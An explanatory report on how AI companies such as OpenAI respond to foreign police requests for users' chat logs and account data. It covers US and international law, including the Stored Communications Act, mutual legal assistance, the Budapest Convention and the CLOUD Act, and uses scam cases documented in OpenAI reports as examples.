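# How AI companies handle requests from foreign police for chat logs and account data

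## What police ask AI companies for, and why the request crosses a border

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep records that show who opened an account, when and from where that person logged in, and often the full text of their conversations with the chatbot. Police want these records as evidence, just as they have long wanted email and telephone records. The best-known providers are American, so a detective in Jakarta or Sydney who wants a suspect's chats has to ask a company in another country for them, or ask that country's government to obtain them. This problem is common in online fraud and extortion cases, because the offender and victim can be in different countries.

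A romance scam that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named "Date Bait" gives an idea of what such records contain. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, the scammers were very likely in Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. They bought social media advertisements for a dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis", and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram. There a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each man to complete increasingly expensive "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest demand, for an invented fee, the "kill". They blocked each victim once he had sent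 all he could.

The same people used ChatGPT to run the office. It compiled daily reports that listed each victim, the staff working on him and his estimated "kill" value in rupiah. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and analysed financial accounts. At least one user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. These records would be very useful to a detective, though the figures in them need checking. OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on the scammers' own inputs, which it could not verify. A prosecutor would still need bank records and statements from victims.

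Other groups have used ChatGPT in similar ways. In "False Witness", a scheme from the same report, people posing as lawyers offered to recover money for people who had already been scammed, asked for a 15% "service fee" upfront, and had ChatGPT produce a fake New York State Bar membership card. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. One of its methods was closer to extortion, with some members impersonating police and telling their targets to pay fines for serious crimes.

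### What a provider may hold

The records are either content data or non-content data. Content data is what a user typed or uploaded and what the AI system returned. Non-content data is information about the account, such as the name, email address, payment details and login records. Subscriber information is the non-content data that identifies the account holder. The law usually sets a higher bar for content, so police may be able to get a suspect's name and card number on grounds that would not be enough to get any of the chats.

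Non-content data mostly helps police identify the user. In a phishing case from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A match like that ties an account to a crime before anyone reads a prompt. Police can trace a payment card to a bank, which will normally have checked its customer's identity. The IP address used to log in, a number that identifies an internet connection, can lead them to a building. It is much less useful if the user hides it with a VPN, as did members of another network in OpenAI's February report, probably in China, when they used ChatGPT.

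Even a correct name on an account does not prove who was typing. In October 2026 the FBI said that an OpenAI engineer had used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant a secret recording device at the office (Gioino 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Scam compounds make the problem worse, because the person typing may be a trafficking victim and the organiser whom police most want may never have opened an account. Users in the Poipet network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

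Content data is much stronger evidence of intent. Someone who asks for a reply in the voice of a nonexistent lawyer will struggle to explain it innocently. But chats can help the defence as well as the prosecution. In Sydney, prosecutors want to rely on a man's ChatGPT conversations in a case over almost 9,000 restricted court documents, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). They allege that he used the chatbot to write the downloading software and sought "coaching" on what to tell police. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised, and suggested that the prosecution must prove he knew it was. The question might be evidence of honest doubt or a guilty conscience. Much depends on whether he typed it before or after the downloads, which is one reason police want the timestamps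 along with the text.

Prompts also contain other people's words. In October 2025 OpenAI described scammers who pasted in messages they had apparently received from their targets and asked the model to carry on the conversation in character. Police may be able to identify victims who never complained from those messages. The "False Witness" group used ChatGPT to draft instructions for sending cryptocurrency and asked victims for screenshots as proof of payment. If a scammer uploads one of those screenshots, the provider may hold a wallet address or an account number that investigators can trace. Uploaded files and generated images can themselves be evidence, as with the forged bar card or the fake passports that the Poipet network made.

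AI companies may hold records of more than the conversation itself. ChatGPT can draw on stored "memories" of a user and on the user's standing instructions, according to OpenAI's guidance on consumer data. Either might reveal the user's home town or job. AI agents, systems that act for a user inside other programs, take in far more. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a meeting at which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, said that tools connected to someone's email, workplace messages or browser may have access to private communications, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. In ChatGPT, data from a connected app stays with the conversation that used it even after the user disconnects the app, according to OpenAI. An AI company may therefore hold copies of emails that police would otherwise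 have to seek from the email provider, including emails from people who have never used the chatbot.

But O'Shaughnessy also pointed out that a company can disclose only what it has collected and kept. It must also have stored the data in a way that links it to a user. For example, in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes a process intended to remove or mask personal information before the handover. Those conversations might well include a scammer's chats and still be useless to a detective who has only a name. The same limit applies when police have a prompt and demand that the company identify whoever entered it (a reverse prompt search).

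### How long the records last

Each provider sets its own retention periods. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, even if it is archived. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Files can remain after the chat is deleted. If a scammer deletes the chat that produced a forged document but forgets the copy in the account's file library, the document is still in the account.

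OpenAI may still keep a deleted chat if it has already removed the link to the account, which makes the chat of little use to police, or if it must keep the chat longer for "security or legal obligations". It sets no limit on how long it can keep chats for the second reason. That exception could matter a great deal in fraud cases if it covers accounts that OpenAI has banned, but the published rules do not make clear whether it does.

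OpenAI applies different terms to business customers who build their own products on its models. They connect through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and "Date Bait" used one to automate part of its conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and under a "zero data retention" agreement it never logs them. The automated part of a scam may therefore disappear from OpenAI's logs while the staff's saved ChatGPT conversations remain.

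Much of this deletion stopped for four and a half months in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers wanted OpenAI's output logs, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence of copyright infringement. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request for wholesale preservation in January, but on 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June (VentureBeat, 2025). On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order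 To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI could go back to deleting chats on its usual schedule, except for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had listed. It also had to keep the data it had already set aside, apart from chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Later that October, OpenAI said it was still storing limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access, and only for "meeting legal obligations". The company did not say whether a police warrant would count as such an obligation. If it would, a scammer in Cambodia who deleted his chats that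 summer is more exposed to police requests than one in London who did the same.

### Chats from a device and chats from a provider

Police often read chats without asking the AI company. Anyone who unlocks a phone or laptop that is logged in to ChatGPT can see the chat history, and people also save or print their conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) covers a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and notes that in many cases police don't need the company's records.

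In *United States v. Heppner*, an American fraud prosecution, the FBI obtained a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by searching his home under a warrant. A grand jury had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. Agents took documents and electronic devices, including about 31 documents recording exchanges in which he had worked out possible defences. Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects a lawyer's preparation for a case, kept these documents from the government. The decision did not test what Anthropic must give to police, because the government already had the documents from the search.

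News reports often don't say where chat records came from. Information Age mentioned a New York man who had failed to keep records of his Claude use out of his case, but not how those records were obtained. In its account of the Sydney prosecution, police seized two laptops and prosecutors want to use the defendant's chats, but the article doesn't say whether the chats came from the laptops. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI answered a request from Australian police.

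Police need only a local warrant to seize a suspect's laptop, but it may lack anything the suspect has deleted, and the suspect can edit saved documents. The provider can add login records and sometimes chats that the user deleted within the past month. In cross-border fraud cases, police usually can't get the suspect's laptop.

### Where police powers stop

Suppose that one of the "Klub Romantis" victims goes to the police in Surabaya. His phone holds the Telegram messages, and his bank has a record of the payments. The scammers' phones are in Cambodia, and their prompts are with OpenAI in the United States. If the Chinese-speaking supervisors are Chinese citizens, police in China may also open an investigation. Indonesian officers can search a house in Surabaya, and an Indonesian court can order a bank there to hand over its records. But the officers cannot search an office in Poipet or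 a server in California, because international law bars a state from exercising police powers on another state's territory without its consent. They would also need data from companies other than OpenAI, since the advertisements ran on social media and the conversations took place on Telegram. OpenAI notes that such groups seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models.

Foreign police can ask their own government to seek the American government's help, a procedure known as mutual legal assistance. They can also send a request or order straight to the company, known as a direct request. The law of the company's home country then determines how much it may hand over. For American providers, that is mainly the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which is strictest about content.

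Either way, police have limited time. The victim of a romance scam may take weeks to accept that the relationship was fake, and if the scammer deletes the chats on the day he blocks the victim, OpenAI ordinarily erases them within 30 days. Police therefore often begin with a preservation request, which asks the company to keep specified data while they seek the legal authority to obtain it. The request does not give police access to the data, and it cannot recover anything the company has already erased.

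## 1986 to 2017: requests between governments and the Budapest Convention

When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act (SCA) in 1986, it included no rules for foreign police. Their legal position depends on how the Act separates content from account records, and on a definition Congress added twenty years later.

### What an American company may give foreign police

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), forbids a company that offers communication or storage services to the public to "knowingly divulge" the contents of users' communications to "any person or entity", including foreign police. An order from a Belgian or Philippine court does not lift this ban, because the exceptions cover only American legal process and, since 2018, orders from countries that have a special agreement with the United States.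 A company that violates the ban risks a lawsuit from the user. The Act protects it from such suits if it obeys a warrant, subpoena or court order "under this chapter", but a foreign order does not qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is the kind of service the Act covers. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines this question.

Most of the other exceptions are of little use in a fraud case. A company may disclose content with the consent of the sender or the recipient, but a scammer is unlikely to consent. The victim whose messages he pasted into ChatGPT probably cannot consent either, since she was not part of his exchange with the chatbot. A company may disclose content to protect its own rights or property, but the victim's savings are not the company's property. It may also send content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American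 clearing house, with a report of child sexual exploitation, which is relevant when a scammer sexually extorts a child.

One exception, worded more loosely, lets a company give "a law enforcement agency" content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. The Act's definitions, in section 2711, do not include "law enforcement agency", so a foreign police force could argue that it qualifies. But a company that searches its own service for scammers would struggle to claim that it obtained the resulting content inadvertently.

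Under the Act, a company may not give account records to a "governmental entity" without legal process or one of a few exceptions, but it may give them to anyone else. Section 2711 limits the term to "a department or agency of the United States or any State" and to local bodies within a state, so it does not cover the Indonesian police. OpenAI may therefore choose whether to give police in Surabaya the name, card number and login records behind a "Klub Romantis" account, but it may not give them the chats.

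In one respect this leaves foreign police better off than the FBI, because a willing company can give the Indonesian detective the card number on request. An FBI agent ordinarily needs at least a subpoena for the name and card number, and a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" for most other records. In practice, the agent needs a warrant for chats. The Act would allow American police to get some content older than 180 days with less than a warrant, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the large providers have insisted on one since. With the right document, however, the agent can force the company to comply, while the detective has no power under American law to compel a company that refuses.

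#### Emergencies and preservation

The Act also has an emergency exception, which lets a company disclose content if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The company may disclose it only to a "governmental entity", which again means an American one. The exception referred to a "Federal, State, or local governmental entity" until 2006, when Congress deleted the first four words and, in the same law, added the definition that excludes foreign governments. The exception still had this wording in the 2024 print of the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, and the definition was unchanged as of June 2025.

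Suppose police in Manila learn that guards in a scam compound are about to kill a worker, and believe that a supervisor's chats would show where the worker is. Under the wording of the Act, an American company cannot send the chats to the Philippine police, but it can send them to the FBI, which can pass on what the police need. The company may give the supervisor's account records directly to Manila, with or without an emergency. Losing savings does not count as an emergency under the Act, however large the sum, but an extortion victim's threat of suicide probably does.

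When an American agency asks, a provider must preserve the records it holds for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. A foreign police force can ask for the same thing, and the company may agree, but only an American agency can require it to.

### One request, from Manila to California and back

Suppose a detective in Manila is investigating a romance scam and knows the email address behind a ChatGPT account. She can ask OpenAI who holds the account, but to get the chats she needs mutual legal assistance. The Philippines has had a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) with the United States since 1996.

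She first writes down the facts of the case, the crime under Philippine law, the account, the relevant dates and why she thinks the chats contain evidence. The request then goes to her country's central authority, the Department of Justice in Manila, which checks it and sends it to Washington. A request from many other countries would also need translating.

In Washington, the request goes to the Office of International Affairs (OIA), part of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. A lawyer there checks it against the treaty and considers whether its facts would satisfy an American judge. If not, the office sends questions back to Manila, where they are passed down the same chain to the detective. This can happen more than once.

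When the request is ready, a federal prosecutor takes it to court. Section 3512 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign requests for assistance in criminal investigations and prosecutions* (2021), allows a federal judge to issue the orders needed to carry out a foreign authority's request. Since Congress added that section in 2009, prosecutors have been able to apply in Washington even if the company is in California, so they no longer have to split a request for records from several companies among several courts.

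For chats, the judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the account contains evidence of a crime. Foreign police often find this standard hard to meet, because in many countries a prosecutor can order a company to produce records with weaker justification. The detective could not meet it just by saying that her suspect uses ChatGPT and that scammers often do. She would have a much better case if the account's email address had also sent messages to victims, as reportedly happened in the phishing case that OpenAI described in 2025. The standard applies even if the suspect is not American and has never been to the United States.

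The judge also has to consider dual criminality, the condition that the conduct is a crime in both countries, even if the offences have different names. Treaties differ on when they require it, and some do so only when the request involves a search. Under Section 3512, a judge may issue a search warrant only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison under American federal or state law. A romance scam would easily meet this test, but insulting a king would not, and free speech protections would also be an obstacle to a warrant in that case.

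If the judge signs the warrant, American officials serve it on OpenAI. The company collects the data and delivers it to the officials, who check that it falls within the warrant. The Office of International Affairs then sends the data to the central authority in Manila, usually with a certificate that the records are genuine, and the central authority passes it to the detective. She never has to deal with the company, which may know little about her case beyond what the warrant contains.

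The chats may well lead to other accounts, each of which may need another request. France, for example, investigated Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates killed two French officials while freeing him from custody. The office carried out dozens of requests for that investigation, covering more than 175 electronic accounts, according to the DOJ Criminal Division's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*. French and Romanian police caught him and ten accomplices. The procedure can therefore support a large and urgent investigation, but a detective investigating a fraud against one pensioner cannot expect the same attention as a nationwide manhunt after the killing of two officials.

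### How long it takes

A request to the United States is usually said to take ten months, an approximate average from 2013. The figure comes from *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, a report by the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which President Barack Obama set up after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The digital rights group Access Now repeats the figure and adds that some requests take years. In 2014 the committee of countries that oversees the Budapest Convention found that requests among its members normally took six to 24 months, and that police abandoned many investigations as a result.

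Newer figures are hard to interpret. The European Commission was still citing an average of ten months in 2018, when it proposed its own faster rules, but this may have been the American estimate again. Meanwhile, the American office had been trying to improve. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), the office decided in 2013 that it had to reform the process because of "a critical vulnerability to national security".

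In the most recent official evidence, its budget request for 2027, the DOJ Criminal Division told Congress that the office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and that its more time-intensive work risked longer response times for foreign partners. The Division had a reason to stress the workload because it was asking for money, but none of the three new programmes it sought funds for was for this office. They dealt with stock manipulation, tariff fraud and the online exploitation of children. The office may gain from a general increase in the Division's staff, which had fallen from 899 authorised positions in 2025 to 806 in 2026. The office also replaced its 20-year-old computer system in 2025, which may help. On this evidence, a detective would be unwise to plan on much less than ten months.

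That is a serious problem when the evidence is a chat log that the suspect can delete. If an American agency asks the company to preserve it, the SCA's two 90-day periods total about six months, so an average request could outlast them. By then, the scammer may also have moved to new accounts, and the money is usually long gone.

### Countries without a treaty

In 2017 the United States had no mutual legal assistance treaty with Indonesia or Cambodia, the two countries in the "Klub Romantis" case. Police in countries without a treaty have traditionally used letters rogatory, which are requests from a court in one country to a court in another, normally sent through diplomatic channels. An Indonesian court's letter would go from Jakarta to the embassy in Washington, then to the State Department and on to the Justice Department. The extra stops make it slower than a treaty request. The receiving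 country has no duty to help, but may do so as a courtesy and in the hope that the other country will return it.

An Indonesian letter can still lead to a warrant, because section 3512 covers requests from a "foreign authority" whether or not there is a treaty, but the section doesn't lower the standard for issuing one. Another law lets American courts order people to produce documents for foreign proceedings without a criminal warrant. Such an order will not get the chats from the provider, since courts have held that the SCA does not let companies release content in response to a civil subpoena.

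Broader treaties fill part of the gap. Indonesia and the United States are both parties to the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which they can use as a basis for mutual legal assistance in serious cases involving an organised group and more than one country. The convention would not cover a lone scammer, but it would probably cover the group behind "Klub Romantis".

### What the Budapest Convention requires

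The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, was the first treaty on computer crime. The United States helped draft it and ratified it in 2006. It has spread far beyond Europe. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026 and became the 82nd party, effective 1 September, according to *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Two more states had signed without ratifying, and 13 others had been invited to join. China, India and Russia have not joined.

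Each party to the convention must write certain crimes and police powers into its own law and help the other parties collect electronic evidence. Article 8, on computer-related fraud, requires each party to punish anyone who, for economic gain, dishonestly causes another person to lose property by entering or altering computer data or by interfering with a computer system. The drafters mainly had in mind people who manipulate data processing, for example by making a false entry in a bank's system. It is doubtful whether Article 8 applies when a scammer invents a woman and persuades a man to send her money, because the scammer has deceived the man without manipulating data processing.

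Article 14 of the Budapest Convention extends its police powers well beyond its list of crimes. States must make these powers available for any offence committed using a computer, and for collecting electronic evidence of any offence. They must also cooperate with each other across the same range of cases. A detective can therefore use the Convention in an ordinary fraud case, or in a murder case where the killer consulted a chatbot.

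Powers this wide could easily be abused, and Article 15 is the main protection. It requires each state to limit them in line with its human rights obligations and the principle of proportionality. Where appropriate, the limits must include supervision by a judge or another independent body, and restrictions on the scope and duration of a measure. But the article sets no common standard of proof, so one party may require probable cause and a judge's approval while another requires only a prosecutor's signature, and both can say that they comply.

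#### Orders to companies

Article 18 requires states to be able to issue two kinds of production order. The first orders a person in the state's territory to produce data that the person possesses or controls, which can include content and data stored on a server elsewhere. The second orders service providers that offer their services in the territory to produce subscriber information, and does not extend to content.

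In a guidance note adopted in March 2017, the Convention's committee took the view that a company can count as offering its services in a country, and so fall under the second part of Article 18, without any legal or physical presence there. On that reading, the Philippines, which joined the Convention in 2018, should be able to order OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user in Manila. The note is not binding, however, and it leaves open what happens if the company refuses.

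The Convention binds states, but it does not oblige a company in California to obey a Philippine order, or oblige the United States to make the company obey. If OpenAI declines an order, the Philippine government can fine it under Philippine law, though it would need a way to collect the fine. It can also send a request to the US government and wait for a response. A later protocol is meant to close this gap for subscriber information.

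Companies often answered direct requests even though they were not obliged to. The committee counted well over 100,000 requests in 2015 from parties other than the United States to six large American companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The companies disclosed data in roughly 60% of cases. The SCA allowed this because the police were foreign and the data did not include the content of communications.

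#### Saving data and reaching it directly

The Convention does more for preservation. Article 16 requires each party to be able to have specified data preserved quickly, for up to 90 days at a time. Article 29 extends this to requests from other parties. A country that receives such a request must preserve the data for at least 60 days, so that the requesting country has time to send a formal request for disclosure. Once the formal request arrives, the receiving country must keep the data until it decides on that request. The data can therefore be kept through a ten-month wait, which six months of preservation would not cover, provided that both countries are parties and the formal request arrives in time. A state generally can't demand dual criminality before it preserves data, though it may reserve the right to do so for crimes that the Convention does not define.

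To speed up requests, Article 35 also requires each party to have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with trained and equipped staff. The U.S. contact point is the Justice Department's computer crime section. If the detective in Manila learns on a Saturday night that her suspect is deleting chats, the Philippine contact can ask the American one to get the remaining chats preserved. The network also provides technical and legal advice. Obtaining the chats still requires a warrant, so they stay with the company until a judge approves the request.

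Article 32 allows police to obtain data without asking the other government in two situations. They may look at data that is open to the public, wherever it is stored. They may also use a computer in their own country to reach data stored in another party's territory, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data gives "lawful and voluntary consent". A suspect who agrees to log in to ChatGPT in front of a detective would normally meet this condition, as would a victim who shows police her own account.

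The committee advised in 2014 that service providers are unlikely to be able to give valid consent for their users' data, because they normally hold it without owning or controlling it. In any case, OpenAI could not use Article 32 to avoid the SCA's bar on disclosing content. The article also applies only when the data is in the territory of another party to the convention, and police often don't know where a cloud company has stored it.

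Article 27 provides a procedure for mutual legal assistance between parties that have no other treaty. A country that joins the Convention can therefore send requests to the United States through its central authority instead of using letters rogatory. The same American office handles these requests, and American judges apply the same standard.

### The Yahoo and Skype cases

In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor in Dendermonde was investigating a fraud in which people using Yahoo email addresses had bought electronic goods without paying. He directly asked Yahoo, an American company with no office in Belgium, to identify the users. Yahoo refused and told him to go through mutual legal assistance. He instead charged the company with failing to cooperate, which is a crime under Belgian law.

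In 2009 the Dendermonde court fined Yahoo €55,000, plus €10,000 for each day it failed to comply. An appeal court in Ghent acquitted the company, ruling that the law did not cover webmail services. Belgium's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the acquittal in 2011. A second appeal court acquitted Yahoo again, this time because the prosecutor had sent his demand abroad, and the Court of Cassation overturned that too. In 2013 a third appeal court, in Antwerp, convicted the company and set the fine at €44,000. The Court of Cassation upheld the conviction on 1 December 2015.

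The court held that Yahoo had submitted to Belgian law by taking an active part in Belgian economic life. The company used the web address yahoo.be, showed advertisements based on where its users were, and offered them help in their own language. The court also denied that Belgium was exercising its powers on American soil, since no Belgian officer had to go there and Yahoo only had to send information. Critics can reply that employees in the United States would still have to search for the records and hand them over because a Belgian prosecutor had told them to. The court's reasoning would let every country where a service is popular give orders to its provider.

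ChatGPT could meet the Belgian test in many countries. OpenAI sells subscriptions to people there and answers them in their own languages.

Skype's case went further because the police wanted content. In 2012 an investigating judge in Mechelen ordered the Luxembourg-based company to help intercept a suspect's calls. Skype supplied some account data but said that it was technically unable to intercept the calls, and that Belgium had to ask the Luxembourg authorities for help. The Mechelen court fined it €30,000 in 2016. The Antwerp appeal court upheld the fine in November 2017, as did the Court of Cassation in 2019. The courts rejected the technical argument because Skype had designed its own system and chosen to offer it in Belgium.

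Belgium won both arguments, but the rulings were of limited use to its police. The prosecutor in Dendermonde had waited eight years for a final ruling on a request for a few names, far longer than the average mutual legal assistance request takes. The fines were trivial for companies of that size. A state has more leverage over a company that has staff or money within its reach. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president in São Paulo because the company had not handed over WhatsApp messages in a drugs case. A judge ordered his release the next day, and WhatsApp said it did not have the messages.

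Yahoo could have complied without breaking American law because the prosecutor wanted only account records. If he had asked for emails, the company would have had to choose between a Belgian fine and a breach of the SCA. In 2018 findings, printed just before the SCA in the U.S. Code, Congress recognised that providers face "potential conflicting legal obligations" when a foreign government orders them to produce data that American law may forbid them to disclose.

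## 2018 to 2026: the US CLOUD Act and its agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for a Microsoft customer's email account as part of a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were on a server in Dublin, and the company argued that an American warrant could not reach them. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. The ruling alarmed prosecutors because some cloud companies move data between countries automatically, so a warrant might reach a suspect's emails one week but not the next. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question before the Court ruled. President Trump signed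 the CLOUD Act on 23 March, which made the case moot, as Daskal (2018) explains in *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0*.

People often confuse the Act's two parts. One covers American police access to data stored abroad. The other lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign police to send orders directly to American companies.

### American warrants for data stored abroad

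A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores the data. If OpenAI keeps a French customer's chats on a server in Paris, an FBI agent with a warrant can obtain them. The agent needs the same warrant as for chats in California because the Act did not change the warrant standard, as Daskal (2026) stresses in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*.

The rule also applies to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States to come under its courts' jurisdiction. In *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a briefing for Canadian policymakers, Appleton (2026) argues that having American customers, investors or subsidiaries could be enough.

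A provider can ask an American court to cancel a demand that would force it to break another country's law. The CLOUD Act explicitly grants this right only when the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and the other country has an agreement under the Act. In other cases, including conflicts with French law because France has no agreement, the provider has to rely on older case law about respect for foreign legal systems.

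Foreign governments object mostly to this part of the Act. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French government data from the company's cloud. American demands for data stored abroad seem to be rare. Microsoft received 5,560 demands for consumer data from American police in the first half of 2024, and 52 were warrants for content stored outside the United States. However, those figures exclude its business and government customers. The French senators were also worried about what American law allows, as well as how often police use it.

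Foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act continued into November 2026, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to counter them, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026). EconoTimes (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he gave the diplomats until 19 December to raise the issue with their counterparts.

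### Which countries can have an agreement

Each CLOUD Act agreement lifts the Stored Communications Act's bar on disclosing content to police in one foreign country. Section 2523 of Title 18 of the US Code sets the conditions. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, must certify to Congress that the country's law provides "robust substantive and procedural protections for privacy and civil liberties". The Attorney General must consider the country's record on fair trials, free expression, arbitrary arrest and torture, and whether it has clear rules on how its agencies collect, keep and share data. The country must also have adequate laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, which it can show by belonging to the Budapest Convention.

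Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses. No court may review the certification, but the Attorney General must reconsider it every five years. If the government doesn't renew it, the agreement loses its effect under the Act.

The CLOUD Act's conditions for an agreement rule out many of the countries most affected by online fraud. Cambodia and Myanmar, where many scam compounds operate, would have little chance of certification. The Philippines belongs to the Budapest Convention, but it would also have to satisfy the US government about its police and courts.

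### What an order must contain

Suppose a detective in Leeds is investigating a romance scam against a British pensioner and knows the email address behind the scammer's ChatGPT account. Under section 2523, her order must concern a serious crime and identify a particular person, account, address or device, "or any other specific identifier". The email address would be enough to identify the account. Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019), a law firm's summary, concludes that police cannot use the British agreement to collect data in bulk. Police would also struggle to use it for a reverse prompt search, in which they have a prompt and want to find the account that entered it. A government might argue that a long and unusual prompt is a specific identifier.

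The detective also needs "a reasonable justification based on articulable and credible facts". A judge or other independent authority must review or oversee the order before it is enforced or during proceedings to enforce it. The order may not infringe freedom of speech. An order for live interception must have a time limit, and police must show they could not reasonably get the same information by less intrusive means.

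Police may not intentionally target a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, or anyone in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner abroad to get information about such a person. This complicates fraud cases, because the detective may not know who is behind the account. If the login records suggest that the user is in Texas, the detective will have to go back to mutual legal assistance.

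A partner country also may not issue an order on behalf of another government. If police in Surabaya asked British police to obtain the "Klub Romantis" chats for them, Britain would have to refuse. British police could seek the same chats for their own investigation if the group had also defrauded people in Britain, but the British agreement requires them to get American consent before passing the data to Indonesia.

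### From Leeds to the company

British police have to send orders for OpenAI through the Investigatory Powers Unit at the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*. The unit checks that each order complies with the agreement, then sends it to the company without an American judge or prosecutor seeing it first.

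The agreement makes it lawful for OpenAI to answer but doesn't require it to. The CLOUD Act added an exception to the SCA for orders covered by a certified agreement, and gave companies that rely on it in good faith a defence against lawsuits from users. Under Section 2523, any duty to produce data "shall derive solely" from the law of the country issuing the order. When the British agreement took effect, the US Department of Justice's *Landmark U.S.-UK Data Access Agreement Enters into Force* announced that companies in either country "may respond" to the other's government.

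A company that thinks an order breaks the agreement can object to the Home Office and, if that fails, to the US Justice Department, which can declare that the agreement doesn't cover the order. If OpenAI refused a valid order, the British government could try to enforce it under British law, much as Belgium did with Yahoo under its own law. Britain would have more leverage than Belgium had, because OpenAI has an office in London.

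### Serious crimes and covered providers

The United States and the United Kingdom signed their agreement in October 2019, and it came into force on 3 October 2022. A similar agreement with Australia followed in 2021 and took effect in January 2024. The US Department of Justice (2020) sent the UK agreement to the Senate with an explanation of how it met each condition in section 2523.

Section 2523 doesn't define a serious crime, but both agreements set the threshold at a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. In England fraud carries up to ten years and blackmail up to 14, so the detective's case qualifies however little the pensioner lost. The conduct only has to be a crime in the country issuing the order. Without a dual criminality test, the United States relies on other protections. For example, Britain must get American permission before using the data as evidence in a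 case that the United States has said may raise free speech concerns. In turn, the United States must get British permission before using data from a British company in a case where prosecutors seek the death penalty.

Both agreements predate ChatGPT, but their definition of a covered provider is broad enough to include companies that run chatbots. The British agreement covers private companies that offer the public a way to communicate, or to process or store computer data, through a computer system. Lawyers could dispute whether typing to a chatbot counts as communicating, but it would be much harder to dispute that OpenAI and Anthropic process and store data for the public. The definition also covers companies that store data for such a provider, which could include the cloud company whose servers hold the chats. It would not cover an AI system that a bank runs only for its own staff.

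The agreements matter to an AI company mainly if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If it doesn't, the Act would not stop the company from voluntarily giving chats to any foreign police force.

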